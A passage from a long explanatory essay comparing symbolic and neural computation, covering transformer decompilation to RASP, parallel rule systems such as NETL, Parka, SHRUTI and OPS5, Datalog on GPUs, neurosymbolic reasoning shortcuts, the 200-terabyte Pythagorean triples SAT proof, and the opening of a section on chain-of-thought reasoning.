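The extracted programs were perfect on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also closely matched five tasks with continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object, which MIPS cannot handle. However, Zhang and colleagues left out tasks whose rules their formula language could not express. They warn that tasks combining information from many positions may need more layers as the input gets longer.

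### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small, ordinary transformers into a version of RASP, a programming language designed to describe what transformers compute. The translation is exact if a step that rescales the activations can be replaced by a fixed multiplication.

An exact translation is far too long to read. Each attention head can copy any information that earlier layers produced, so the program needs a new variable for each pairing of a head with an existing variable. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows from 2 to 11, then 56, then 281 over three layers. By the same rule, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of GPT-2 Small, would need about 49 trillion variables.

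Huang and colleagues therefore expand the program in stages and remove the parts that hardly affect the output. They also try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as "find the same token". They accept a program if, on at least 90% of inputs, it gives the same answers as the network at every position that counts.

The method often produced short programs for networks that still worked on inputs longer than those in training. One program finds the most common token by counting, and another copies text by the same two steps as the letter-and-number program. The method did not succeed for networks that failed on longer inputs. Huang and colleagues suggest that those networks rely on more entangled mechanisms. The method may also be part of the reason, since its assumption about rescaling tends to hold for the networks that generalise.

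### Does convertible mean findable?

A commenter on 1a3orn's post argued that interpretability research weakens the case for building AI from matrices, because if a successful interpretation turns a network into a symbolic program, people could have built that program directly. 1a3orn replied that being able to convert a network into another form doesn't mean anyone could have found that form without the network, and gave the example of the enormous decision tree that is equivalent to a ReLU network.

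A single ReLU shows how the conversion works. The larger of two numbers x and y equals y + ReLU(x − y). The formula gives x when the ReLU is on and y when it is off, so the equivalent tree has one test, whether x is greater than y, and two outcomes.

For a larger network, the tree tests each ReLU in turn. Once we know which are on, the rest of the calculation is a weighted sum of the inputs, which we can write at the end of the path. The tree for one of the ACAS Xu networks could therefore need up to 2³⁰⁰ endings, although many combinations of on and off may be impossible. The tree also still contains numeric weights, because each test compares a weighted sum with zero.

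The first reader objected that such a tree is merely equivalent to the network, while an interpretation should recover the steps the network actually takes. Training finds those steps with limited computation, and people who understood the problem could presumably find them with less. Another reader pointed to chess, where programmers' handwritten rules for judging positions worked reasonably well until neural networks replaced them.

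The reversal experiment supports 1a3orn's distinction, since a correct program existed and training did not find it. But people had already written that program, so the experiment shows a weakness of one search method, not of building programs directly. People also knew how to sort, count and add before any network learned to, so the first reader is right that we could have solved problems like these without a network.

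The argument about computation is weaker. Training optimizes a network to perform its task, and finding a readable program in it is a separate search that can fail. MIPS failed on almost half of its tasks even though every network was perfectly accurate. Huang and colleagues' exact translation follows the network's own steps but still grows exponentially before pruning.

A task for which nobody knows a short rule would test the disagreement better. Finding names in news articles comes closest, and the program extracted for that task was a collection of learned word groups and weighted votes. A person could inspect this program but would not have written one like it directly.

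## Rule systems on parallel machines

Friedman, Wettig and Chen had to extract their programs from trained networks and then work out what the code meant. In older AI systems, people wrote the facts and rules themselves, so each one was readable from the start. The main difficulty was speed, and researchers began designing parallel hardware for these systems in the 1970s, long before GPUs made neural networks practical.

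### Passing markers through a network

If we hear that an animal called Clyde is an elephant, we immediately know his colour, how many legs he has, and that he doesn't build nests in trees. A computer told the same thing would have to deduce these facts. Fahlman (1977), in *A System for Representing and Using Real-World Knowledge*, argued that existing programs were much too slow at this. The best general theorem provers slowed to a "glacial pace" when they had more than a few dozen facts.

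His alternative was a network in which every concept and every statement has its own simple processor. The network is usually called NETL, after the language he designed for storing knowledge in it. A concept's processor, or node, can hold about a dozen markers, each either present or absent. Links carry markers from node to node. An ordinary computer outside the network sends commands, such as "pass marker 1 down every 'is a' link", and all the links carry out each command at the same time.

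To find every animal, the computer puts a marker on "animal" and instructs the links to pass it down. The marker reaches "reptile" after one step and "lizard" after two. Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983), in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI*, point out that the time depends on the longest chain of links, rather than on the number of answers as it does on an ordinary computer. If every category has ten subcategories and the hierarchy goes six levels down, a marker reaches all 1,111,110 items below the top in six steps. If a second marker is on everything grey, one more instruction finds all the grey animals, because each node only has to check whether it holds both markers.

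NETL's parts are easy to read and its answers are easy to trace, because each node stands for one concept, each link represents one relation, and a person can follow the links that a marker took. The names still need the same justification as those in Wentworth's sidewalk network. Because NETL stores each fact in one place, a fact is lost if its processor fails.

NETL could not handle approximate matches, because a marker can't represent that an animal is probably grey or that it fits four features out of five. Fahlman and colleagues called marker-passing systems very poor at this, and unsuitable for recognising an object when its parts are ambiguous out of context or when it appears from an unfamiliar angle. For those tasks they proposed the Boltzmann machine, a network with numeric connection strengths that spreads each concept over many units. They acknowledged that such systems are harder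 to analyse, and they didn't know how to make theirs follow chains of relations such as "part of" as cleanly as NETL did.

Fahlman left harder reasoning, such as solving puzzles or working out a voltage in a circuit, to ordinary programs that run one step at a time. He ran his tests on a simulator. In *Design Sketch for a Million-Element NETL Machine* (1980), he estimated that a machine with a million elements would need about 7,000 chips.

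### Inheritance on the Connection Machine

The Connection Machine was a supercomputer with up to 65,536 small processors. At each step, a processor either carried out the same instruction as the others or sat idle, much like a thread in a GPU warp. In *Knowledge representation on the connection machine*, Evett, Spector and Hendler (1989) write that the machine's original design drew largely on NETL, but that little AI research was being done on it.

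Parka stores concepts as "frames" and connects them by relations between two frames at a time. Its main inference is inheritance. A frame takes on the properties of the categories above it unless a more specific category contradicts them, so facts about penguins override facts about birds. Parka can also reason about sets and about parts and wholes.

A typical query asks for every frame that has several properties at once. According to the University of Maryland's *PARKA-CM*, the time for such a query grows as d + m, where d is the depth of the hierarchy and m is the number of properties. On most ordinary systems it grows as m × bᵈ, where b is the average number of branches below each category. With five properties, ten levels and three branches, the two expressions give 15 and 295,245. These figures leave out constant factors, and the first assumes at least one processor per frame.

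The researchers tested Parka on random networks of up to 256,000 frames and on Cyc, a hand-entered collection of common-sense knowledge that then had about 32,000 frames and 120,000 links. Parka answered queries with up to 22 properties in less than a second. *Massively Parallel Support for Computationally Effective Recognition Queries* reports times of tenths of a second for more than 100,000 frames.

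Parka was fast because it concentrated on a few kinds of inference. The rule "If someone gives you an object, you own it" involves three things and two relations, and it is neither inheritance nor a statement about sets or parts.

The speed also did not require a supercomputer. The University of Maryland's *PARKA Publications* describes a later version, Parka-DB, that used an ordinary relational database and a single processor. It could hold more than two million assertions while using less than 16 megabytes of working memory. Keeping most of the data on disk added only about 10% to the running time.

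### Binding variables by rhythm

A rule about giving needs variables, because it has to apply to any giver, recipient and object. Variables are difficult to represent in a network whose nodes can only be active or inactive. If the network represents both "John gave Mary a book" and "Susan bought a car" by activating the nodes for all the people, objects and roles involved, it does not record who did what. The same activity could mean that Susan gave John a car.

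Shastri and Ajjanagadde (1990), in *From Simple Associations to Systematic Reasoning*, solved this with timing. In their design, later named SHRUTI, nodes fire in a repeating rhythm, and a person or object fills a role if their nodes fire at the same moment in each cycle. The network in their example contains two rules: whoever receives an object owns it, and owners can sell what they own. If John gives Mary a book, the firing pattern becomes:

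| Moment in the cycle | Who or what | Roles that fire at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | John | giver |
| 2 | Mary | recipient, owner, possible seller |
| 3 | The book | thing given, thing owned, thing that can be sold |

The network starts with John, Mary and the book in the three roles of "give". A link makes the "owner" node fire in time with the "recipient" node, and therefore in time with Mary. Another link makes the node for the possible seller fire in time with Mary too. The "giver" node has no link to either role of "own", so no later node fires in time with John.

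All the rules that apply can be applied at the same time, so the time for an inference depends on the length of the chain of steps, not on the number of rules. The network grows only in proportion to the number of facts and rules it stores. Shastri and Ajjanagadde calculated that a network of slow, neuron-like elements could hold millions of rules and still draw conclusions within a few hundred milliseconds.

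We can read the rules from the links, but we can read the current conclusions only from when the nodes fire. Someone who recorded which nodes were active, but not when they fired, would know that somebody owned something, but not who or what.

The timing also limits what the network can infer. Each individual needs a separate moment in the cycle, and the researchers put the plausible maximum at about seven or eight individuals. They add that no system could draw every valid inference in time proportional to the length of the inference chain, so theirs had to give up some kinds of inference to be fast at others.

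### Why rule interpreters gained so little

Most rule-based programs of the 1980s ran on ordinary computers. Many used OPS5, a language for rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". An OPS5 program has a working memory of current facts. It repeatedly finds all the rules whose conditions match those facts, chooses one, and carries out its actions, which usually change the facts.

Anoop Gupta and colleagues concluded in 1986 that parallel processing made rule systems less than ten times faster, even though a system can have thousands of rules and a program can check each one separately. They gave three reasons. Each change to working memory affects only a few rules. Some of those rules take much longer to check than others. And a program makes only a few changes before it has to stop and choose the next rule.

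Suppose a change affects 30 rules, of which 29 take one millisecond each to check and one takes ten. A single processor needs 39 milliseconds. Thirty or more processors still need ten, because the slowest rule takes that long, so the program runs only 3.9 times faster.

Splitting the work on each rule into smaller pieces helps with the uneven times. Gupta, Tambe and colleagues did this on a real machine in *Parallel Implementation of OPS5 on the Encore Multiprocessor*, when most published results came from simulations. One application ran 12.4 times faster with 13 processes, which is close to ideal, but 13 is far fewer than the Connection Machine's 65,536 processors. *Parallelism profiling of an Ops5 production system interpreter* examines parallelism at the level of single instructions and reports a speed-up of at most eight, even if communication between processors took no time.

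### Thousands of readable rules

The best-known OPS5 program was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' computer orders, add missing parts and plan how the parts fitted together. In 1987, Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that XCON had grown to about 6,200 rules and that roughly half of them changed every year. The program worked well enough, but it was becoming harder to change.

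In an invented example in the same style, one rule is "if a disk drive has no controller and a controller has a free port, connect them", and another is the same rule for tape drives. Each rule is clear on its own, but if only one port is free, the result depends on which rule runs first, and neither rule refers to the other.

OPS5 settles such conflicts by a general policy of preferring rules that match the most recent facts and, if there is a tie, rules with more conditions. Suppose a programmer wants the tape rule to apply less often and adds the condition "and the order includes a tape cabinet". For orders with a tape cabinet, the tape rule now has more conditions than the disk rule, so the added condition gives it priority in a tie that it might previously have lost.

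Reading a rule shows what it does when it fires, but predicting when it will fire therefore requires knowing which other rules could match at the same time. A program can still trace an answer by listing every rule that fired for a customer's order. XCON's developers responded with a method called RIME, which organised the rules around explicit steps so that the sequence in which they fired no longer depended on such side effects.

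### Joining facts on a GPU

The rule language Datalog avoids this problem. A basic Datalog program adds facts but never removes them, so its rules lead to the same conclusions in whatever order they run. Programmers use it to analyse software and to query networks of facts.

Take four towns, A, B, C and D, with one-way roads from A to B, B to C, C to D, and A to C. Two rules define which towns can be reached from which:

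path(x, y) if road(x, y)

path(x, z) if path(x, y) and road(y, z)

The first rule turns the four roads into four paths. The second rule then requires a join, which combines each path with every road that starts where the path ends.

| Path | Roads from its end | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | B to C | A to C (already known) |
| B to C | C to D | B to D (new) |
| C to D | none | – |
| A to C | C to D | A to D (new) |

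In the next round, the program only needs to examine the two new paths. Both end at D, which has no roads leading out, so the program stops with six paths.

It can also record which facts support each conclusion. The path from A to C has two justifications, the direct road or the two roads through B. The record for A to D is therefore

(AC and CD) or (AB and BC and CD)

The conclusion still holds if the road from A to C is closed, but not if the road from C to D is closed. This explanation is more exact than most explanations of a neural network's answer.

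To do the join on a GPU, software can sort the roads by starting town and build an index of where each town's roads begin in memory. Each thread takes one path, looks up its end in the index and counts the matching roads. In the table above, the counts are 1, 1, 0 and 1. Each thread starts writing its results at the position equal to the sum of the earlier threads' counts, which gives 0, 1, 2 and 2, so the threads can write at the same time without overwriting one another. The software then sorts the results, removes duplicates such as the second A to C, and adds the new paths to the old ones.

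This suits a GPU much better than OPS5 would, because the threads all apply the same rule to different facts, and a large graph supplies millions of facts per round. OPS5 had to choose among many rules after each small change.

Yihao Sun and colleagues published GPUlog, a Datalog engine for GPUs, in 2025. On one analysis of a web server's code, it ran up to 45 times faster than Soufflé, a leading CPU engine. A related engine, VFLog, stores each column of a table separately and ran about 2.5 times faster than earlier GPU engines. Lobster, which can also attach probabilities to facts, ran several times faster on average than Scallop, an established system for combining neural networks with rules. All these figures come from the engines' own developers.

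A GPU helps less when a conclusion takes many rounds to reach. A single chain of 1,000 roads takes 1,000 rounds to produce all its paths, and no round adds more than 1,000 paths, so most of a large GPU sits idle. The rounds can't run in parallel because each one uses the results of the one before. A program that searches for a satisfying assignment to a logical formula, by contrast, can split the search into independent cases.

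The records can also grow much faster than the conclusions. If a journey has 20 stages, each with a choice of two routes made up of two roads each, there are only 80 roads but 1,048,576 ways to complete the journey. A program that lists every justification separately soon runs out of memory. In this example, a program can avoid the problem by storing the choices at each stage once and combining them, but not every set of facts allows such a short record.

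### When a neural network supplies the facts

The facts so far have come from people or databases. In a neurosymbolic system, a neural network produces facts from raw inputs such as photographs, and explicit rules derive conclusions from those facts. Suppose a network reads the four roads from a photograph of a map and gives each a probability of 90%. If the readings are independent, the direct justification for A to D has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the route through B has a probability of 0.9³ = 0.729.

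We can't add these numbers, since the total would be more than 1. Both routes need the road from C to D, so the probability is

0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.81)) = 0.883

Doing this exactly for large sets of rules is #P-hard, like the counting problem for a single neuron. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, describe a common approach that turns the rules into a circuit of additions and multiplications. Once the circuit exists, a tool called KLay can rearrange it to speed up evaluation by running it in parallel on a GPU, but the circuit can be exponentially large. Marra and colleagues still reject the claim that neurosymbolic systems can't scale, because approximate methods work well for some large problems, including protein design.

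The record of the rule steps is still exact, but it now begins with the network's readings. Marra and colleagues write that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't show how the network produced its symbols. If the system wrongly outputs that D can be reached from A, we can trace the mistake to a road that isn't on the map. To find out why the network detected a road there, we have to study its activations, as we would for any other network.

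The symbols can also have the wrong meaning without causing any errors in training, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Marra and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to label pedestrians as red lights, because the car should stop for both. If engineers then reuse the network in an ambulance that is allowed to drive through red lights, the ambulance may not stop for pedestrians.

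An even simpler shortcut can arise when a network labels three images of handwritten digits and learns only from the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. The network can label every image 0, which always satisfies the rule because 0 + 0 = 0, and learn nothing about digits. This is another case of McDermott's wishful mnemonic, except that the name now belongs to an output of the network and the rules depend on that output.

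Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, looked for such symbols in trained systems. One task was to identify a plant from a photograph of a leaf. A network judged the leaf's edge, shape and texture, and a decision tree from a forestry database used those judgments to name the plant. They compared Scallop, whose network had been trained on the task, with Gemini, a large Google model that received only instructions. They then asked people about leaves that Scallop had identified correctly and Gemini had not.

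| Feature | Share of Scallop's symbols that people judged wrong | Agreement between people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | 58.8% | 0.32 |
| Shape | 60.0% | 0.34 |
| Texture | 46.7% | 0.05 |

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, so people could hardly judge texture from the photographs. Scallop's network had assigned a texture to each leaf, and the decision tree had used it to reach the right name. In a task about family relationships, Scallop reached the right answer using a made-up fact, "Benjamin is the son of Timothy". Among the cases that only Scallop got right, it had the correct symbols in none of the family problems, 16% of the leaf problems and 14% of a set of questions about pictures of simple objects.

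The researchers chose cases where Gemini had failed, so these percentages don't apply to all of Scallop's answers. But they show that accurate final answers are poor evidence that the symbols are accurate. A reader of the trace would have seen a valid chain of rules ending in the right name, but the chain was based on features that most people couldn't see in the leaf.

Stein and colleagues recommend getting the symbols from large pretrained models instead, since these don't learn their symbols from the rules and are less likely to distort them. With the models they tested, which newer ones have since replaced, this approach did better than trained systems on two of five tasks and worse on three. The gap shrank as the models grew. Using pretrained models may give more accurate symbols, but it also moves the recognition into a much larger network.

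People can check symbols directly if they have the right answers to compare them with. In a concept bottleneck model, for example, the network learns each intermediate concept from examples that people have labelled. This makes the concepts' names more trustworthy, but somebody has to choose the concepts and usually label the data, and neurosymbolic systems are often presented as a way to avoid that work.

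Proofs about the rules also depend on the network that turns images into symbols. *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget* (Banayeeanzade and Rostami, 2025) proves that a rule-based learner keeps everything it learned about earlier tasks, but only if that network never changes.

### Checkpoints in an opaque process

Symbols can be useful even if nobody can explain how the network chose them. Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, proposes building AI systems with several checkpoints where the system must express an intermediate result in terms people understand. The later steps must depend on that result, so that changing it changes what the system does.

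Yang's example is a system that handles refund requests. It has to fill in the refund amount before it pays, and a person or a program can check that value. Suppose the system reads a long complaint and enters $500 when the customer paid $50. A check against the order would catch the mistake before the refund was paid. Replacing the value would then correct the payment, without anyone needing to know which words in the complaint caused the error.

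Each checkpoint has a meaning fixed in advance, but an opaque computation supplies its value. Yang thinks this is the right compromise for language models. Making every part readable would prevent superposition and so, he argues, greatly reduce the number of concepts a model can represent. A single checkpoint would show too little of a long computation to reveal where a mistake began.

This is an argument for a design, not a test of one. A refund amount is also an unusually good checkpoint because the company's records contain the right answer. A checkpoint such as "the customer is honest" would be just as easy to read but much harder to check.

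Yang names several obstacles to using this approach more widely. Nobody has a set of symbols that covers everything a language model can discuss, and he cites Cyc's decades of work as evidence that people can't write one by hand. Existing systems mostly follow a fixed sequence of steps for one task. It is also unclear which knowledge should be symbolic. Exact rules suit the syntax of a programming language, but whether two words are near-synonyms is a matter of degree.

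### One tree learned by two methods

Comparisons between symbols and weights usually involve systems that also differ in many other ways. *Taxonomic Networks* (Wang, Haarer and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by using a symbolic and a neural method to learn the same kind of structure, a tree of categories that become more specific towards the bottom.

The symbolic method, based on a 1987 program called Cobweb, stores a prototype at each node. For images, the prototype records each pixel's average brightness and how much it varies. Each new image moves down the tree from the top. At each branch, the program puts the image in an existing category, starts a new one, merges two categories or splits one, whichever makes the categories most informative. The neural method puts a neuron at each branch to compute how strongly an image belongs on the left or the right, and training adjusts all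 the neurons together.

A program can translate the prototypes into weights. With one pixel, and with equally common categories on the left and right, the formulas are

weight = (left average − right average) / variance

bias = (right average² − left average²) / (2 × variance)

If the pixel's average brightness is 0.8 in one category and 0.2 in the other, with a variance of 0.1, the weight is 6 and the bias is −3, so the neuron sends an image left if its pixel is brighter than 0.5. But averages of 0.9 and 0.1 with a variance of 0.133 give the same weight and bias. The weight and bias therefore specify the boundary between the categories but not what a typical member looks like. To recover the averages, the researchers have to run the data through the network and average the images that reach each node.

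Both versions consist of real numbers, but the symbolic one is easier to read because its numbers form a picture of a typical shirt or shoe, while the neuron's describe a boundary.

Wang and colleagues trained both the symbolic and the neural method on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They ran the symbolic method on one CPU core and the neural method on an NVIDIA A40 GPU.

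| | Symbolic accuracy | Neural accuracy | Symbolic time | Neural time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.42% | 96.29% | 86 s | 133 s |
| Clothing | 84.04% | 86.72% | 89 s | 131 s |
| Colour photographs | 33.73% | 37.95% | 234 s | 169 s |

The symbolic method was more accurate on all three sets when there were few training images, but the neural method overtook it on clothing and photographs when there were more. Neither method did well on the photographs, where guessing would get 10% right and ordinary image networks get over 90%. The experiments compare trees trained by each method, not trees translated from one form to the other, and the researchers didn't test whether people understood either version.

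The symbolic method was competitive on a single core because it does much less work. A tree with eight levels and two branches at each node has 255 nodes, but each image follows one path, so the program updates only eight of them. The neural method computes all 255 for every image, which is wasteful but gives the GPU a large amount of identical arithmetic. This made the neural method faster on the larger colour images. Wang and colleagues also tried to run the symbolic method in parallel, but its discrete choices, such as which branch to take, were hard to implement on hardware built for matrices.

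## A 200-terabyte proof found by parallel search

Unlike the rounds of a Datalog program, a search through separate cases can run on hundreds of processors that never communicate. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used such a search to settle an old question about whole numbers, producing a proof of almost 200 terabytes made entirely of true-or-false symbols.

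A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. In the 1980s the mathematician Ronald Graham asked whether we can split the whole numbers into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. Separating odd from even numbers fails because the even group contains 6, 8 and 10.

Heule and colleagues found that a suitable split exists for the numbers 1 to 7,824 but not for 1 to 7,825. No suitable split exists for longer lists either, because they include the numbers 1 to 7,825. A computer can check a split of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that none exists for the first 7,825, it has to rule out all 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible splits, and that number has 2,356 digits.

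### From triples to clauses

A SAT solver, the kind of program that checked the logic gate networks for fairness, looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses. Each clause joins its conditions with OR, unlike the clauses of a Tsetlin machine, which use AND.

Let x5 be true if the number 5 is in group A and false if it is in group B, and likewise for the other numbers. The triple 3, 4, 5 then needs two clauses:

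x3 OR x4 OR x5

NOT x3 OR NOT x4 OR NOT x5

The first clause fails only if all three numbers are in group B, and the second only if all three are in group A. Doing this for every triple up to 7,825 gives 18,944 clauses involving 6,494 numbers. The remaining numbers belong to no triple.

Heule and colleagues then simplified the list. If a number occurs in only one triple, the solver can ignore that triple, because the number can be placed last, in whichever group keeps all three from being together. Removing the triple may leave other numbers with only one, so the step can be repeated. This left 14,672 clauses about 3,745 numbers. The two groups are also interchangeable, so the researchers put 2520, the number that occurs most often, in group A.

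### A million separate searches

A solver mostly works out the consequences of its choices. If 3 and 4 are in group A, 5 must be in group B. If 12 is also in group B, 13 must be in group A, because 5, 12 and 13 form a triple. When a chain of consequences puts a complete triple in one group, the choices that started it can't all be right. The solver adds a clause that rules out that combination, then tries another.

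One processor would have taken years, so Heule and colleagues divided the problem with a method called cube-and-conquer. A first program repeatedly picked a number and created two cases, one for each group the number could go in. It chose each number by trying out candidates and estimating how much each would narrow down the rest. This produced a million cases, each defined by 12 to 49 choices. The program then split every case further, and a second program solved the pieces.

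The researchers ran the cases on 800 processor cores of Stampede, a supercomputer at the University of Texas, and finished in about two days. The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or roughly two minutes per case. Unlike the threads of a GPU warp, these cores could each follow a different path, and a slow case held up only the core working on it.

Much of the speed came from a numeric formula for choosing where to split. The researchers estimated that the job would take 300,000 hours with the program's default settings. They adjusted the formula's constants by hand until the job ran almost nine times faster. The proof's correctness doesn't depend on the values they chose, so nobody has to justify them. Bad values would only have made the search slower.

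### What the checker does

Solvers are complicated programs and can contain bugs, so Heule and colleagues had theirs write a proof in a format called DRAT. The proof lists the clauses that the solver adds (and those it deletes to save time) and ends with the empty clause, which has no conditions and so can never be satisfied. A separate, simpler program checks in order that every addition is legitimate.

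The researchers' project page, *Introduction for the general public*, gives a small example. The task is to split the numbers 1 to 9 into two groups so that neither contains three different numbers with a + b = c. There are 512 possible splits, but the proof that all of them fail has only four lines:

1. x1 OR x4
2. x1
3. x4
4. the empty clause

To check the first line, the program assumes it is false, which puts 1 and 4 both in group B, and works out the consequences.

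| Sum | Already placed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 and 4 in B | 3 in A |
| 1 + 4 = 5 | 1 and 4 in B | 5 in A |
| 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 and 5 in A | 2 in B |
| 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 and 4 in B | 6 in A |
| 3 + 6 = 9 | 3 and 6 in A | 9 in B |
| 3 + 5 = 8 | 3 and 5 in A | 8 in B |
| 1 + 8 = 9 | 1, 8 and 9 in B | contradiction |

So at least one of 1 and 4 must be in group A, and the checker accepts the line.

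The second line puts 1 in group A. Following consequences isn't enough to establish this, so the checker uses another rule, confirming that any solution with 1 in group B would still be a solution if 1 moved to group A. The move could break the solution only by putting all three numbers of a sum in group A, and the checker rules this out for each of the seven sums that contain 1. The third line puts 4 in group A by the same rule. With 1 and 4 both in group A, the steps in the table, with the groups swapped, again lead to a contradiction, which justifies the empty clause.

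The proof for 7,825 uses the same two rules. Its first part justifies the simplifications. The second contains a million proofs, each showing that one case has no solution. The third merges the cases in pairs to show that they cover every possibility. For example, if no solution has 60 and 65 both in group A, and none has 60 in A and 65 in B, then none has 60 in A. The merging continues until every possibility is ruled out.

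The proof took up 14 terabytes even when compressed, so the researchers published a 68-gigabyte file that records how they split the cases. Anyone can use this file to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 hours of processor time and check the proof in another 16,000. *The Science of Brute Force*, a 2017 article by Heule and Kullmann, reports that the proof also passed a checker that researchers had proved correct with Coq, a program for verifying mathematics.

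A checker can't verify that the clauses describe the intended problem. If the program that wrote them had wrongly included 2, 3 and 4 as a triple, the proof might be valid while the claim about Pythagorean triples was false. That program has 19 lines, so people can read it. With proofs written by AI, people can likewise read the statements and leave the rest to a checker. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) found that the statements people need to read make up 0.263% of the text in a collection of such proofs published by OpenAI.

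### Why 7,825?

The search did turn up a partial explanation. Once 2520 is in group A, every solution for the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5180 and 5865 in group A, and 625 and 7800 in group B. But

5180² + 5865² = 7825²

625² + 7800² = 7825²

The first triple keeps 7825 out of group A and the second keeps it out of group B. Anyone can follow this last step, but the reason those four numbers have to be in their groups is hard to find in the search.

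A person could check this proof without understanding the result. Every symbol has an exact definition, and any line can be verified, though reading the whole proof at 20 characters a second would take more than 300,000 years. Someone who finished would still not know why the limit is 7,825 rather than 5,000 or 20,000. They also couldn't use the proof to predict the limit for three groups. Heule and Kullmann know only that this limit, if it exists, is above 10 million.

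### Does the proof explain anything?

Kullmann acknowledged that the solution gives no underlying reason, according to UT Austin's *Marijn Heule Uses Texas' Stampede Supercomputer to Crack 200-Terabyte Math Proof* (2016), a reprinted *Nature* story. The story links this to a common objection to computer proofs, that mathematicians want to understand things and not just collect facts. Its example is the Erdős discrepancy problem, about how evenly a sequence of +1s and −1s can be balanced. Researchers solved a special case in 2014 with a 13-gigabyte computer proof, and a year later Terence Tao proved the general result by ordinary methods.

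Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had already used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map, but people designed the cases in that proof, which number 663 in an improved version. In the Pythagorean proof, a program both chose the cases and checked them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) points out that a patient person could in principle have verified the four-colour proof by hand, and calls the Pythagorean one "a pure certificate".

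In *The Science of Brute Force*, Heule and Kullmann reply that knowledge can matter more than understanding. Engineers use the same solvers to verify hardware and railway systems, where knowing that a failure is impossible matters more than having an elegant reason. They also argue that some short statements, which they call "alien" truths, may have only enormous proofs, and that mathematicians who ignore these truths will leave random gaps in what they know. However, Heule writes in *Everything's Bigger in Texas* that a shorter proof would have been preferable.

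The defence is convincing about whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about explanation. Heule and Kullmann suggest that people could learn something by studying the proofs, for example by seeing which of the original clauses a proof needs. They concede that proofs for problems like this one usually need most of the clauses, so the method gives limited insight.

### Shortening machine proofs

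A result with a huge proof can still have a simple explanation. A chessboard with two opposite corners removed can't be covered with dominoes, because each domino covers one white and one black square, and the missing corners have the same colour. *Apply All, Prove Once* (Bryant, Battleman and Heule, 2026) reports that Kissat, a modern SAT solver, needs more than 65 million clauses to prove this for a 20-by-20 board.

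Solver proofs repeat the same reasoning for different variables, while mathematicians prove a lemma once and reuse it. Bryant and colleagues added reusable lemmas to the DRAT format. One test problem was to colour a 10-by-10 board with ten colours so that no two squares a queen's move apart share a colour, which is impossible. Each row, column and long diagonal would have ten squares of different colours, so it would have to contain every colour, which is obvious to a person but hard for a solver to discover.

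Proving it separately for every line and colour took 427,240 steps. Applying a single lemma to all 22 lines reduced this to 9,773. The solver finished in 12.5 seconds with these facts, but hadn't finished after an hour without them. The complete proof still had 403,613 steps, because the lemma shortened only the part people already understood.

The researchers had to write the lemmas themselves, and they did not try the method on Pythagorean triples. It may help less there, because Heule and Kullmann describe that problem as random-like, with no symmetry except swapping the two groups. Other kinds of machine proof can also be shortened. *Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted* (2026) shortened 117 long algebraic proofs by 56.7% on average, and cut one of them from 180 steps to 34. A person can read 34 steps, but a 56.7% reduction would still leave the Pythagorean proof at more than 80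 terabytes.

Shorter proofs aren't necessarily clearer, either. Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) note in *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations* that solver proofs build up long, complicated clauses. An explanation for people should instead establish one simple fact at a time, for example that a Sudoku cell must contain a 4 because of its row and column. Their software turns solver proofs into such explanations up to 100 times faster than earlier methods.

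Even a human-readable proof may be too tedious for people to check. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) used a SAT solver to study ways of combining voters' rankings that give no voter a reason to lie. Readers can inspect some steps of the human-readable proof for one case, but the researchers say verifying all of it by hand would be extremely tedious. They could not provide a human-readable proof for four voters and four alternatives, because the solver's argument covers thousands of combinations of rankings.

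Some mathematicians use solvers to find ideas and then write the proof themselves. *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (Przybocki et al., 2026) argues that critics of SAT solving should see it as an early stage of discovery rather than the end goal. In *Structural rigidity in the Erdős-Graham two-set permutation problem* (2026), large SAT experiments revealed the patterns behind the main theorem, but the entire proof is human-readable and no step depends on a solver.

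## Language models reasoning in words or in vectors

Many language models write out intermediate steps before answering a hard question. These steps are also a sequence of symbols, and ordinary English is much easier to read than a solver's clauses. But no checker confirms that each step follows from the earlier ones, or that the answer depends on them. Researchers have also trained models to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which can take fewer steps.

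### What one step can carry

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out in one pass. The usual remedy is for the model to write down an intermediate result, then read it back as input for the next pass. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to jotting down your working on a hard maths problem. Researchers call the written text a chain of thought.

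At the end of each pass, the model has a vector, a list of activations for the current position in the text. It uses the vector to score every token in its vocabulary, picks one, and feeds that token into the first layer at the next position. Attention gives later positions some access to earlier activations, but only the token goes back to the first layer.

A computer stores each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as an integer, and a table converts that integer back into text. The size of the integer has no meaning, so tokens are symbols in the strict sense, and they come with readable labels.

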